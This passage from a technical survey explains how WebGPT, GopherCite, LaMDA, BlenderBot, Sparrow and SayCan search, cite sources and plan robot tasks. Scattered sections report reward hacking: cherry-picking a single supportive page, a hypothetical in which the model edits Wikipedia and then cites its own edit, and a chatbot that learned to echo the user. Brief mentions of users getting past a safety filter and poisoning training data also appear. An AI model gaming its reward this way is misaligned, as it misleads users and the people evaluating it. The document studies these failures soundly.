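| Best of 64 | The top-voted Reddit answer | 69% |
| Best of 64 | The cloned model, one attempt | 68% |
| Reinforcement learning, one attempt | The cloned model, one attempt | 58% |

Nakano and colleagues credit the comparisons for the first result, because a model that only imitates people would not normally beat them. In that result, however, the model's answer was the best of 64 attempts, while the person made only one.

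The Reddit result is weaker evidence of WebGPT's ability, even though it looks more impressive. The researchers removed WebGPT's references and hired new contractors to make the test fairer, but its answers still differed in style from the Reddit ones. Many questions on the forum also get only a few hasty replies. For the question about bad words, the top-voted answer did little more than recommend a podcast. Still, WebGPT did much better than the best system from Krishna and colleagues, which used much less computation and beat the Reddit answers only 23% of the time.

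A test on trivia questions gives a better idea of what browsing added. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on 256 questions from TriviaQA, once with only the question as input and once with WebGPT's answer included. Including WebGPT's answer raised accuracy from 58.7% to 69.5%, and from 39.0% to 52.4% on questions that did not overlap with the training set. These gains came from the cloned model without best-of-n sampling. An earlier system built for trivia questions scored 70.5% with far less computation.

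### Why 64 attempts beat reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling both optimize for a high score from the same reward model, but best-of-n sampling requires no extra training. By the formula given for InstructGPT's reward model, the 68% preference for best-of-64 corresponds to a difference in score of about 0.75, and the 58% preference for reinforcement learning to about 0.32, so best-of-64 gained more than twice as much. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the cloned model's score by about 0.13. If that trend continued, matching the gain from best-of-64 would take more than 300,000 demonstrations.

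Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons. The simplest is that 64 attempts use more computation than one. A model also can't know in advance which web page will be useful. With 64 attempts it can visit many more sites, and the reward model chooses after seeing what each attempt found. Reinforcement learning also needs careful tuning.

Another possible explanation is that the reward model was less reliable on the unfamiliar answers that reinforcement learning produced, since its training data came mostly from cloned models and best-of-n sampling. Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling brought little further benefit. Reinforcement learning makes a model's attempts more alike, which leaves less to choose from.

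Best-of-n sampling can exploit a flawed reward model too, because the top-scoring answer may be one that the model overrates. The researchers therefore checked the chosen answers with a second reward model, trained on different comparisons. Suppose they have N answers to a question, sorted from the lowest to the highest score under the first reward model, and call them S₁ to S_N. If R is the score from the second reward model, the expected score of a best-of-n answer is

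Σᵢ₌ₙᴺ [C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)] × R(Sᵢ)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the probability that Sᵢ is the best of n answers drawn at random. With four answers and n = 2, there are six possible pairs. The top answer wins three of them, the second wins two, the third wins one and the last wins none, so the weights are 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0. This estimate predicted people's preferences well up to n = 64, though Nakano and colleagues expected it to become too optimistic for much larger n.

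The method takes a lot of computation. With 64 attempts of up to 100 actions each, one answer could take 6,400 browsing commands. For a fixed amount of computation, a moderate number of attempts worked best, and for the smallest model, with 760 million parameters, that number was only four.

### Questions that invite a false answer

Most of WebGPT's test questions resembled its training questions. For a harder test, Nakano and colleagues used TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark of 817 questions designed to bring out common misconceptions about subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. To make the benchmark hard for GPT-3, Lin and colleagues tested many candidate questions on the model and dropped those it consistently got right.

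A model trained to predict human writing can repeat a popular error because the error is a likely continuation. Lin and colleagues call such answers imitative falsehoods. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a mid-sized GPT-3 answered that it would shatter into a million pieces, while the largest GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. In general, the largest models they tested were the least truthful.

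An answer such as "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so the benchmark also measures whether answers are informative.

| Who answered | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness | 58% | 21% |
| WebGPT, best of 64 | 75% | 54% |
| A person with internet access | 94% | 87% |

The second column of figures shows WebGPT's advantage better. With that prompt, GPT-3 replied that it had no comment to about half of the questions, while WebGPT almost always tried to answer. On the mirror question, WebGPT warned that you might cut yourself and that people might be angry if you had broken the mirror on purpose. Larger WebGPT models also gave more answers that were both truthful and informative than smaller ones did, but larger GPT-3 models did not.

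### The trouble with references

WebGPT still gave false answers to a quarter of these questions, partly because it sometimes relied on bad sources. When asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, it replied that you can make a wish come true "by the power of thought". Its instructions and Bing's ranking both favoured reliable sources, but it had trained on questions from Reddit, few of which involved superstition.

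WebGPT also tended to accept the assumptions in a question. To test this, Nakano and colleagues wrote sceptical, neutral and believing versions of questions about conspiracy theories and misconceptions. The believing versions, such as "Why did the government fake the moon landing?", seemed to produce inaccurate answers more often, though the experiment was too small to be sure. But the models, especially the larger ones, rejected the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and the wording had no clear effect on how often they did either.

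Some of the model's assumptions did not come from the question. When the researchers asked the behavior-cloned model 64 times what a wedding looks like, 20 answers mentioned America or Americans, and only four focused on another named culture.

A more basic problem is that the contractors checked whether the references supported a claim, not whether they gave a fair picture of the evidence. A model can therefore get a high reward by finding one convincing page and ignoring ten that disagree. OpenAI reported early signs of this in its announcement and expected more capable models to do it more. Nakano and colleagues suggested training models to debate, with one looking for evidence against the claim.

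References can also make a wrong answer more persuasive, because they make it look authoritative and people tend to trust automated systems too readily. WebGPT probably made fewer false statements than GPT-3, but Nakano and colleagues did not measure how often it hallucinated on ordinary questions, because contractors had trouble spotting subtle errors. The mistakes they did notice were mostly faulty paraphrases or combinations of real sources, which a reader would be unlikely to catch without opening the links.

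### Training on the live web

WebGPT used the real internet both during and after training. Nakano and colleagues considered what might happen if its browser could also fill in forms. The model could edit Wikipedia to add a sentence supporting its answer, then quote that sentence as a reference. Demonstrators would not have shown it how to do this, but if it ever did so by accident, the reward model would give the answer a high score because it appeared well supported, and reinforcement learning would make the model more likely to do it again.

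This example was hypothetical. WebGPT could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links, and Nakano and colleagues judged the risk from its actions to be very low, though they noted that even following a link can have side effects. They argued that developers should have to provide stronger evidence of safety as models become more capable, even for web access during training. They also proposed "tripwire" tests to catch a model exploiting its access early.

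Some AI safety researchers thought the project set a bad precedent. They worried that reinforcement learning on the internet rewards a model for acting independently where its actions are hard to supervise and can have permanent effects. Others replied that a model capable of doing serious harm with a browser could probably do it without one, so keeping models offline would add little safety and make them much less useful. They also thought it was better to discover bad behaviour while models were too weak to do much damage. The two sides disagreed mainly about how well isolation would protect against a capable model.

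### GopherCite and the option to say "I don't know"

Three months after WebGPT, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeepMind's GopherCite, a fine-tuned version of Gopher designed with more focus on supporting individual claims. The outer program sent the user's question to Google unchanged and gave the model long extracts from the results, up to about 4,000 tokens at a time, so the model did not browse. The model then wrote an answer followed by a supporting quote. During the quote, the program allowed only tokens that continued a passage in the source, so the model could not misquote it.

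Menick and colleagues avoided the cost of human demonstrations by fine-tuning Gopher on its own answers. They prompted it with a few examples, had it write tens of thousands of answers, and kept about 5,000 that people had rated highly for fine-tuning. They then trained a reward model on about 33,000 comparisons and used it to choose the best of up to 64 answers.

GopherCite replied "I don't know" if the same reward model scored even its best answer below a chosen threshold. Raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quote supported it.

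| Questions | Good answers when it tried every question | Good answers when it tried about 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80% | 90% |
| "Explain Like I'm Five" | 67% | 80% |

When GopherCite declines questions, it loses good answers as well as bad ones. Out of 100 Natural Questions, it would give 80 good answers and 20 bad ones if it tried them all. If it tried only 70, it would give 63 good answers and seven bad ones, avoiding 13 bad answers but losing 17 good ones. The result was better on the Reddit questions, where declining 30 out of 100 would avoid 19 bad answers and lose 11 good ones. These figures are rough because each test used only about 120 questions.

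Reinforcement learning gave mixed results. On Natural Questions, picking from 64 answers worked better without reinforcement learning (80% against 75%), as it had with WebGPT. On the Reddit questions, the version with reinforcement learning did better (67% against 58%). Menick and colleagues suspect this was partly because it had trained on more Reddit questions.

On TruthfulQA, raters found 59% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22% were truthful and informative. Some false answers came with accurate quotes about advertising or fiction. When the researchers asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's advertising slogan. When they asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

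The format encouraged such mistakes because few web pages state that Red Bull does not make wings grow, which left little to quote in support of the true answer. WebGPT's higher score may reflect its contractors' attention to the reliability of sources, but different people rated the two systems, so the gap is not a precise measure.

### Research agents and browsing tests since 2025

Newer models do much better on TruthfulQA. A 2025 post by the benchmark's creators, *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, introduced a version in which the model chooses between one true and one false answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model they tried, was probably close to human performance, and larger models no longer did worse than smaller ones. They made the new version after *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a few simple rules could in theory score 79.6% on the old multiple-choice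 version without reading the questions. This flaw does not affect WebGPT's score, because WebGPT wrote out its answers.

Developers now test research agents on questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes the best-known test, BrowseComp, which has 1,266 questions on subjects from entertainment to geography. Its creators confirmed that neither ChatGPT, with or without browsing, nor an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent could solve them. Selecting questions this way makes the test especially hard for those models, as it did with TruthfulQA and GPT-3.

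When a program checks a short answer, an agent can't raise its score by choosing persuasive references, as it could in WebGPT's training. But the score doesn't measure whether the agent could write a balanced account of what it had read, which is what WebGPT's contractors were judging.

Like WebGPT, OpenAI's 2025 web agent had to learn basic skills before reinforcement learning could improve it. WebGPT used a single model to plan the search and carry it out, but some designs now divide this work between models. *BrowseMaster* (2025) uses one version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 for planning and another for carrying out the search.

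These tests are expensive to run. *BrowseMaster* uses a random 200 BrowseComp questions because of limits on its search service. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* introduces a smaller version of BrowseComp for university labs, with 60 questions for developing an agent and 60 for testing it. On 60 test questions, the score of an agent that solves half of them has a standard error of about six percentage points, so a ten-point gap between two agents could easily be due to chance.

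## A chatbot that looks things up: LaMDA

WebGPT treated every input as a question to research. A general-purpose chatbot also receives greetings, jokes and opinions, most of which need no search. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google chatbot that drafted a reply first and looked things up only if the draft contained a claim worth checking. Most earlier chatbots could not look anything up.

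### DialoGPT and Meena

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) turned GPT-2 into a chatbot, DialoGPT, by training it on 147 million exchanges from Reddit. They joined the messages of each exchange into one text, so replying became ordinary next-token prediction.

Chatbots of this kind tended to give bland replies such as "I don't know", which fit almost any message. Zhang and colleagues therefore had DialoGPT write 16 candidate replies, scored each by how well a second model could predict the user's message from it, and chose the one with the best score. Bland replies scored badly because they give few clues to the message. When the researchers tried using this score as a reward for reinforcement learning, the model learned to repeat the user's message, which made the message very easy to predict.

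Judges found DialoGPT's replies more relevant than human replies from Reddit 48% of the time, and the human replies more relevant 43% of the time. This may reflect the quality of the human replies, many of which Zhang and colleagues describe as erratic or reliant on memes. One judge objected that a popular meme did not seem human.

The judges had rated only single replies. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, tested whole conversations with Google's Meena, which had 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 40 billion words from social media. Crowdworkers judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific. "That's nice" makes sense as a reply to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific. A bot that always replied "I don't know" or "ok" made sense 70% of the time, so the researchers averaged the percentages for sense and specificity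 instead of relying on sense alone. On this average DialoGPT scored 48%, Meena 79% and people 86%.

Adiwardana and colleagues also compared many versions of Meena and found that the score closely followed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σᵢ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁))

Meena's perplexity was 10.2, about the same as that of a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/10. Perplexity explained 93% of the variation in the conversation score, so better next-token prediction seemed to lead directly to better conversation.

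However, the score was a weak test of whether Meena's replies were true. Crowdworkers were supposed to mark false replies as not making sense, but the fixed set of test conversations left out factual questions such as how fast a cheetah is. Meena told one user that a cow had gone to Harvard to study "bovine sciences". The user enjoyed the joke, but nothing in Meena's design prevented it from making up facts in serious conversations. Meena also repeated itself, telling another user five times that it would love to go to Japan, once in reply to "are you lying to me?" A simple rule that removed repetitive candidate replies raised the score from 74% to 79%.

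### What a larger model improved

LaMDA's largest version had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena. It trained on 1.56 trillion words, and half of the training data was dialogue from public forums. Thoppilan and colleagues added measures of interest, safety and factual support to Meena's two:

- *Groundedness* is the share of replies with claims about the outside world whose claims authoritative sources support.
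- *Informativeness* counts the same supported replies, but as a share of all replies.

| Model | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Safe | Grounded | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, pre-training only | 76.6% | 46.5% | 10.8% | 84.8% | 45.0% | 29.2% |
| 137 billion, pre-training only | 80.2% | 49.8% | 15.8% | 88.0% | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| 137 billion, fine-tuned for quality and safety | 92.8% | 77.1% | 23.2% | 94.6% | 67.9% | 50.5% |
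| LaMDA, 137 billion, also fine-tuned to use tools | 92.3% | 79.0% | 25.7% | 95.2% | 73.2% | 62.3% |

Thoppilan and colleagues conclude that scale alone improved quality more than it improved safety or factual support. The first two rows only partly support this. Groundedness rose by 13 points, more than any of the quality measures, but it started so low that 42% of the larger model's factual replies still lacked support. Safety rose by only three points, although the model was nearly 70 times larger.

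Pre-training teaches a model to predict its training text, which contains both safe and unsafe remarks, so there is no particular reason to expect a larger model to favour the safe ones. A larger model can memorise more facts, but not ones that change, such as the tennis player Rafael Nadal's age or the time in California. A model can learn to write natural-sounding sentences from thousands of similar examples, but getting a date right may depend on a fact that appeared only a few times in training.

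Fine-tuning helped more than size did on most measures. The fully fine-tuned LaMDA with 2 billion parameters was more sensible and safer than the 137-billion-parameter model that was only pre-trained. But the smaller model was less grounded, at 53.0%, even though it could use the tools.

### Drafting and rating replies

To teach LaMDA to judge replies, the researchers had crowdworkers hold 6,400 conversations with it and had other crowdworkers rate its replies for quality. Another 8,000 conversations, some of them deliberate attempts to provoke LaMDA, were rated for safety. The researchers turned each rating into a short text containing the conversation, the reply, the name of the quality being rated and a 1 or 0. LaMDA could then also predict how people would rate the replies it wrote.

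After the model writes several candidates, the outer program adds the name of a quality to each one and reads off the probability of a good rating. This is cheap, because the model has already processed the conversation and the reply. The program discards candidates that fall below a safety threshold and ranks the rest by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

In an invented example, "That's nice" has probabilities of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05, and a reply about Roger Federer has 0.90, 0.80 and 0.30. Their scores are 2.95 and 3.80, so the program picks the reply about Federer.

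### "TS" or "User"

LaMDA's toolset contained a search system, a calculator and a translator. The outer program sent every query to all three and joined their results. For example, the calculator returned 7856 for "135+7721", and the translator returned "Bonjour" for "hello in French". A tool that couldn't parse the query returned nothing, so the model never had to choose between tools.

The model did have to produce the query, and the first word of its output determined where the text went:

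1. The model drafts a reply to the user.
2. It then processes the conversation and the draft together, and writes a new line.
3. If the line begins with "TS", for "toolset", the outer program sends the rest of the line to the tools, adds a result to the model's input and runs the model again.
4. If the line begins with "User", the program shows the rest of the line to the person, and the loop ends.

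For example, the draft reply to a question about Rafael Nadal might be "He is 31 years old right now". The model then writes "TS, Rafael Nadal's age", and the search system returns "Rafael Nadal / Age / 35". Next, the model writes "User, He is 35 years old right now". It could instead have written another "TS" line, such as a query about Nadal's favourite song. To prevent an endless loop, the outer program limits the number of queries, to four in the paper's main example. SimpleTOD's program queried its database once per turn at a fixed point, whereas LaMDA's fine-tuning determined when it searched and for what.

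In that main example, a user asks for LaMDA's opinion of Rosalie Gascoigne's sculptures. The draft praises them and adds that Gascoigne was one of the artists who inspired Joan Miró. The claim about Miró is plausible but almost certainly false, because by the paper's dates his active years ended in the late 1960s, a few years before Gascoigne's first solo exhibition.

The model writes "TS, Miró and Gascoigne" and gets a passage from an art gallery's website about Gascoigne coming to art late in life. It writes the same query again and gets the second search result, which mentions that Gascoigne had practised ikebana, Japanese flower arrangement, before turning to sculpture. The model then writes a line beginning with "User" that calls Gascoigne's life inspiring, refers to the flower arranging instead of Miró, and links to the gallery's page.

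Neither passage mentioned Miró, so the search had not disproved the claim. The model had learned to replace claims it could not find support for. The user normally sees only the final reply, not the draft or the searches.

### Learning from corrected replies

Crowdworkers taught LaMDA this behaviour by correcting its replies in 4,000 conversations, with about 40,000 turns. For each reply, a crowdworker decided whether it contained a claim that needed checking. Common knowledge didn't need checking, and neither did statements about the character LaMDA was playing, such as "I baked three cakes last week". If a claim did need checking, the crowdworker typed queries into the same text interface that LaMDA would use, rewrote the reply to fit the results, and added links to any web pages used. LaMDA was then fine-tuned on the queries and rewritten replies, which was behaviour cloning, like WebGPT's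 training on demonstrations. Another 9,000 turns were labelled to show whether LaMDA had written its query or correction properly.

The finished system's groundedness was 73.2%, and it gave a link in 65% of the replies that required one. Crowdworkers with the same tools scored much higher on groundedness, even though Thoppilan and colleagues considered them a weak standard because they had little training and no incentive to write good replies. LaMDA's replies were more informative than those of crowdworkers without search tools.

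The tools themselves added only about five points to groundedness, partly because the model made factual claims more often once it learned to use them. The share of replies that made any factual claim, which is informativeness divided by groundedness, rose from about 74% to 85%. More replies therefore contained supported facts, but the share of all replies with an unsupported claim barely fell, from about 24% to 23%.

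The researchers also gave LaMDA roles to play. After a single greeting in the character of Mount Everest, it answered questions as the mountain. Crowdworkers judged 65% of its replies helpful, compared with 18% for the model that had only been pre-trained, but about 30% of LaMDA's replies contained facts that the crowdworkers could not trace to a known source.

### Support and truth

A grounded reply can still be false, because the source may be wrong. Raters were instructed to look for a general consensus in search results, so a widespread misconception could pass. An accurate quotation also supported GopherCite's false answer that Red Bull gives you wings. Thoppilan and colleagues accept that groundedness does not guarantee accuracy, but argue that it lets users judge a claim by the reliability of its source and by how faithfully the reply reproduces the source.

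A link doesn't guarantee that the linked page supports the answer, either. When a user asked how many apples would remain after giving away 18,371 out of 184,624, LaMDA answered six, instead of 166,253, and linked to a homework-help site. LaMDA had a calculator and had just added two large numbers correctly, but this time it would have had to turn a word problem into a calculation. In another conversation, it correctly said twice that the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had not landed on the moon, then told the user that he had brought back moon rocks.

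### BlenderBot 2 and 3

*Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation* (Komeili, Shuster and Weston, 2021) introduced the search method behind Facebook's BlenderBot 2. One model was trained to turn a conversation into a search query, and another was trained to write the next reply using the results. LaMDA worked in the opposite order, writing a reply before it searched. To collect training data, the researchers paired crowdworkers for 9,633 conversations and gave one person in each pair a search engine.

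In a test of the method with BART, crowdworkers marked 5.3% of replies as factually incorrect with search and 7.1% without it. They also found the replies with search more engaging, unlike in the earlier experiment on retrieval and hallucination. Both error rates are probably underestimates, because the researchers who checked replies in that earlier experiment found false content far more often, though on different topics.

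The method typically failed by mixing up facts from its sources. One reply credited Bruno Mars with work on Cardi B's "Bodak Yellow", probably because the two had collaborated on other songs. The search query could also be wrong. One query left out the name of the music venue the user had asked about.

*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) divided each reply into smaller tasks. A single 175-billion-parameter model performed them all, and a code in its input indicated which task came next. It first output "do search" or "do not search". If the output was "do search", it wrote a query, copied a relevant passage from the results, and wrote a reply based on that passage. It also kept notes about the user. From the message "Yes, it's all true, my cat is black!", it might store "I have a black cat."

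Crowdworkers rated about 800 replies from each system:

| System | Knowledgeable | Factually incorrect | Engaging | Overall rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 1, without search | 14.7% | 5.1% | 93.9% | 4.32 |
| BlenderBot 2 | 22.9% | 3.1% | 92.5% | 4.11 |
| BlenderBot 3 | 46.4% | 2.1% | 88.1% | 4.45 |

BlenderBot 3 gave knowledgeable replies twice as often as BlenderBot 2. The one-point difference in errors comes to only about eight replies.

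A comparison with InstructGPT on recent news showed the limits of search more clearly. Judges found BlenderBot 3 more up to date in 82% of cases but split 51% to 49% on which was more truthful. InstructGPT often avoided false statements by offering no information about the topic. BlenderBot 3 copied details from its search results, including some that were wrong or out of date.

Meta, formerly Facebook, put BlenderBot 3 on a public website and planned to train later versions on the feedback. Users flagged 1.1% of its messages as incorrect or nonsensical and 0.16% as rude, but they left no feedback on most messages. A safety filter replaced risky replies with a change of subject, though some users got past it. Hostile users could also spoil the training data. In a test where half the users were trolls, ordinary training led to a 31% error rate. Removing suspect examples, taking each user's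 whole record into account, cut this to 12%.

### Sparrow's written rules

LaMDA and the BlenderBots learned mainly by imitation. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, combined search with reinforcement learning in DeepMind's Sparrow. They started with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and a prompt written as a script with roles for the user, the agent, a search query and a search result. In one version, the outer program compared the probabilities of "Search Query" and "Agent" as the next speaker and continued with the likelier one. In another, the model wrote several replies, half of them after a Google search, and reward models picked the best.

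Glaese and colleagues also wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, including rules against offering financial advice and claiming to have feelings or opinions. LaMDA's praise of Gascoigne would have broken the second of these. In one task, people chose the best of several replies. In another, they tried to make Sparrow break a single rule. The researchers trained one reward model on people's preferences and another on their judgments of whether Sparrow had broken a rule, then used both in reinforcement learning. Because people judged one rule at a time, the researchers could see which kinds of failure remained.

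When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, raters found the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time. That figure can't be compared with LaMDA's 73.2%, because the raters answered a different question about different conversations. People who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations.

The rules could not prevent every kind of harm, because each applied to individual replies. Thoppilan and colleagues give the example of a model that rarely refers to women as chief executives, which is a bias across its replies even if no single reply breaks a rule. Glaese and colleagues found that their training could make such biases worse even as Sparrow learned to follow the rules.

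### What current assistants kept

Today's assistants still use LaMDA's basic control rule, in the loop of commands and results that Lambert describes. Developers have also kept links to sources, BlenderBot's stored notes about the user, and Sparrow's mix of search, written rules and training on human preferences. Assistants now usually search before they answer, rather than drafting an answer from memory and then checking it as LaMDA did. They also send a query only to the tool the model names, instead of to every tool. This matters when some tools can change a database, as in the customer-service tests described earlier.

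## Planning for a robot: SayCan

In 2022, researchers tested whether language models could plan errands for robots while other programs controlled the movements. Unlike a search engine, which returns something for almost any query, a robot can act only when its surroundings allow it. For example, it can't pick up a sponge that is in another room.

### Household plans without training

In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 and Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, how to do household tasks such as making breakfast. They did no further training and put only one worked example in the prompt. They tested the plans in VirtualHome, a simulated home that accepts 42 kinds of action, such as "walk to" and "open".

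A plan counted as executable if the simulator could parse every step and each step was possible when it came up. The fridge has to be open, for example, before anyone can take out the milk. Ten people also judged whether each plan would complete its task. They accepted 78% of GPT-3's plans and 70% of the plans people had written for VirtualHome, though the human writers could use only the simulator's actions. But only 8% of GPT-3's plans were executable. For example, VirtualHome has no action or object that matches "microwave the chocolate milk", though a person would understand it.

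Huang and colleagues therefore listed all 47,522 permitted steps and replaced each step the model wrote with a similar one from the list. A smaller language model, f, turned each phrase into a vector. The similarity between a written phrase â and a permitted action a is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

C(â, a) = f(â) · f(a) / (‖f(â)‖ ‖f(a)‖)

GPT-3 or Codex wrote several candidates for the next step, and the outer program chose the permitted action with the highest value of

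C(â, a) + β × P(â)

where P(â) is the candidate's average log probability per token and β sets how much that counts. "Open TV" might become "switch on TV". The program added the permitted action to the text in place of the original phrase, so the model planned the next step from something the simulator could do. The researchers also chose a more relevant example for each prompt, such as shaving for the task "apply lotion".

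| Model | Executable, before | Executable, after | Correct, before | Correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 7.8% | 73.1% | 77.9% | 66.1% |
| Codex, 12 billion parameters | 18.1% | 78.6% | 64.9% | 54.9% |

The human ratings varied too much for either drop in correctness to be conclusive on its own, but the researchers found plausible causes. No single permitted action matches "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", and some plans ended early because no permitted action was a close enough match.

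The models also received no description of the home and no report of whether a step had worked, so they would plan to take milk from the fridge even if there was none.

### Scoring skills instead of writing steps

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) introduced SayCan, which took the robot's situation into account. The robot, from Google's sister company Everyday Robots, had wheels, one arm and a two-fingered gripper. It had a list of skills, which were short behaviours with names such as "pick up the sponge" and "go to the table".

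SayCan's outer program has the language model, PaLM, compute the probability of each skill's name as the next step, rather than letting it write the plan freely. The plan can therefore include a vacuum cleaner only if the robot has a skill that uses one.

SayCan uses a value function to estimate whether a skill would work now, because scoring alone doesn't show this. A value function estimates future reward, as the DRRN did in CALM. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discount for time, a skill's expected reward is its probability of success.

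Let i be the user's instruction, s the current situation and ℓ the name of a skill. A skill can make progress on the instruction after succeeding or after failing, so

p(progress | i, s, ℓ) = p(success | s, ℓ) × p(progress | success) + p(failure | s, ℓ) × p(progress | failure)

Ahn and colleagues assume that a failed skill makes no progress, which removes the last product. They also assume that a successful skill makes progress with probability p(ℓ | i), the language model's probability for its name. This leaves

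p(progress | i, s, ℓ) ∝ p(success | s, ℓ) × p(ℓ | i)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and proportionality is enough to rank skills. Using p(ℓ | i) this way is a rough approximation, because the probability of a phrase also depends on its wording. Ahn and colleagues warn that even a mismatch between "a" and "an" in a skill's name can cause problems.

The full procedure is a loop:

1. The outer program gives PaLM 17 worked examples, the user's instruction and the steps chosen so far.
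2. PaLM computes the probability of each skill's name as the next step.
3. The program estimates each skill's chance of success in the current situation.
4. It multiplies the two numbers for each skill and picks the skill with the highest product.
5. The robot performs the skill, and the program adds its name to the text.
6. The loop repeats until the chosen step is "done".

Suppose a user spills a drink and asks for help while the robot is across the room from the sponge. The probabilities below are invented.

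| Skill | Language model | Chance of success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| Done | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

The language model gives "pick up the sponge" the highest probability, but the robot can't reach the sponge yet, so SayCan chooses "find a sponge". Once the robot is next to the sponge, the chance of picking it up might rise to 0.80, and SayCan would then choose that skill. In the real kitchen, SayCan responded to a spill by finding a sponge, picking it up and bringing it to the user.

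SayCan estimated the chance of success differently for different kinds of skill. In the main tests, only the "pick up" skills used a learned value function. Its raw values were not true probabilities, so the researchers rescaled them, turning 0.2 or less into 0 and 0.5 or more into 1. The estimate for navigation depended on distance. The program treated putting an object down as always possible and gave "done" a fixed value of 0.1. It had the objects' locations, so "find a sponge" meant driving to a known place.

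### 101 instructions in a kitchen

Ahn and colleagues list 551 skills involving 17 objects, but their main tests used only picking up, putting down and navigation, because the other skills were either too unreliable or rarely useful in longer errands. Teaching the robot to handle objects took far more work than writing the prompt. Over 11 months, people remotely controlled ten robots to record 68,000 demonstrations.

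The researchers gave the robot 101 instructions in a mock office kitchen, where it had learned its skills, and in a real one. Three people judged each plan and each attempt to carry it out, and at least two had to agree that it was successful. In the mock kitchen, 84% of SayCan's plans were correct and 74% of its attempts succeeded. In the real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%.

The table compares SayCan with two versions that ignored the robot's situation. One chose the skill with the highest language-model probability. The other let PaLM generate text freely and then matched each step to the nearest skill, much as Huang and colleagues had done.

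| Instructions | SayCan | Highest probability only | Free writing, nearest skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 101 | 84% | 67% | 74% |
| Robot starts in different places, sometimes holding something | 64% | 18% | 36% |
| Indirect names, such as "something to quench my thirst" | 67% | 53% | 53% |
| Many steps | 73% | 67% | 60% |

*Correct plans, mock kitchen*

Ahn and colleagues write in their introduction that grounding the model in the robot's abilities nearly doubled performance. The totals don't support this, although SayCan made about half as many planning errors as the version that used only the highest probability (16% against 33%). The improvement was much larger when the robot's starting point varied, where information about its situation should matter most. The claim that performance nearly doubled may be left over from the paper's first version, which had no results for PaLM. With FLAN,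 an older Google model with 137 billion parameters, SayCan planned 70% of the instructions correctly, compared with 43% for free writing.

Replacing FLAN with PaLM raised SayCan's planning success from 70% to 84% and its execution success from 61% to 74%, with the same robot and skills. In the free-writing version, PaLM planned 38% of the instructions correctly with 8 billion parameters, 72% with 62 billion and 74% with 540 billion, so most of the gain came from the first increase in size.

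The robot needed the language model. When the researchers gave each full instruction directly to the network that controlled the arm, the robot completed none of the 101. When they instead matched each instruction to the most similar skill or sequence of skills, the robot completed 9%, all of them requests for a single skill.

### What SayCan could not do

The language model caused 65% of the planning errors, and wrong estimates of what the robot could do caused the rest. On long errands, PaLM often gave "done" too high a probability, so the robot stopped after bringing one of two items. PaLM also had trouble with negation, as in "bring me a snack that isn't an apple". Chain of thought helped in a few demonstrations. PaLM first wrote a short explanation of the request, for example that a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine could be a lime soda, and then scored the skills with this explanation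 in its input.

Correct plans also failed when the robot could not perform a skill reliably. In the real kitchen, the robot carried out only about three quarters of its correct plans. When the researchers added skills for using drawers, SayCan planned all 21 requests correctly but completed only a third. The robot often failed to open the drawer wide enough or to shut it fully.

Adding a skill was easy on the language side, since it needed only a name, an estimate of its chance of success and an example in the prompt. But someone still had to teach the robot the movement. If a request called for a skill that wasn't on the robot's list, even a perfect language model could not have planned it.

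SayCan also gave the language model no feedback when a step failed. If the robot dropped the sponge, the text still listed "pick up the sponge" as a completed step, so the model would favour bringing the sponge to the user next. The value functions used the new camera image, but only to estimate which skills were possible next.

### Inner Monologue: reporting what happened

Wenlong Huang, who had led the VirtualHome study, worked with the Google robotics team on *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022), which added such reports to the text. After each skill, the outer program could record whether the skill had succeeded and which objects were in view. The model could also generate a question for a person, whose answer was then added to the text. Most of the "monologue" therefore came from outside the model, unlike the free reasoning in ReAct, discussed below.

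The researchers used SayCan's kitchen again and kept PaLM and the value functions. A trained image classifier reported whether each skill had worked, but people supplied the lists of objects. In some tests, people deliberately made the robot's skills fail.

| Task | SayCan | With success reports | With success and object reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling objects | 50.0% | 62.5% | 75.0% |
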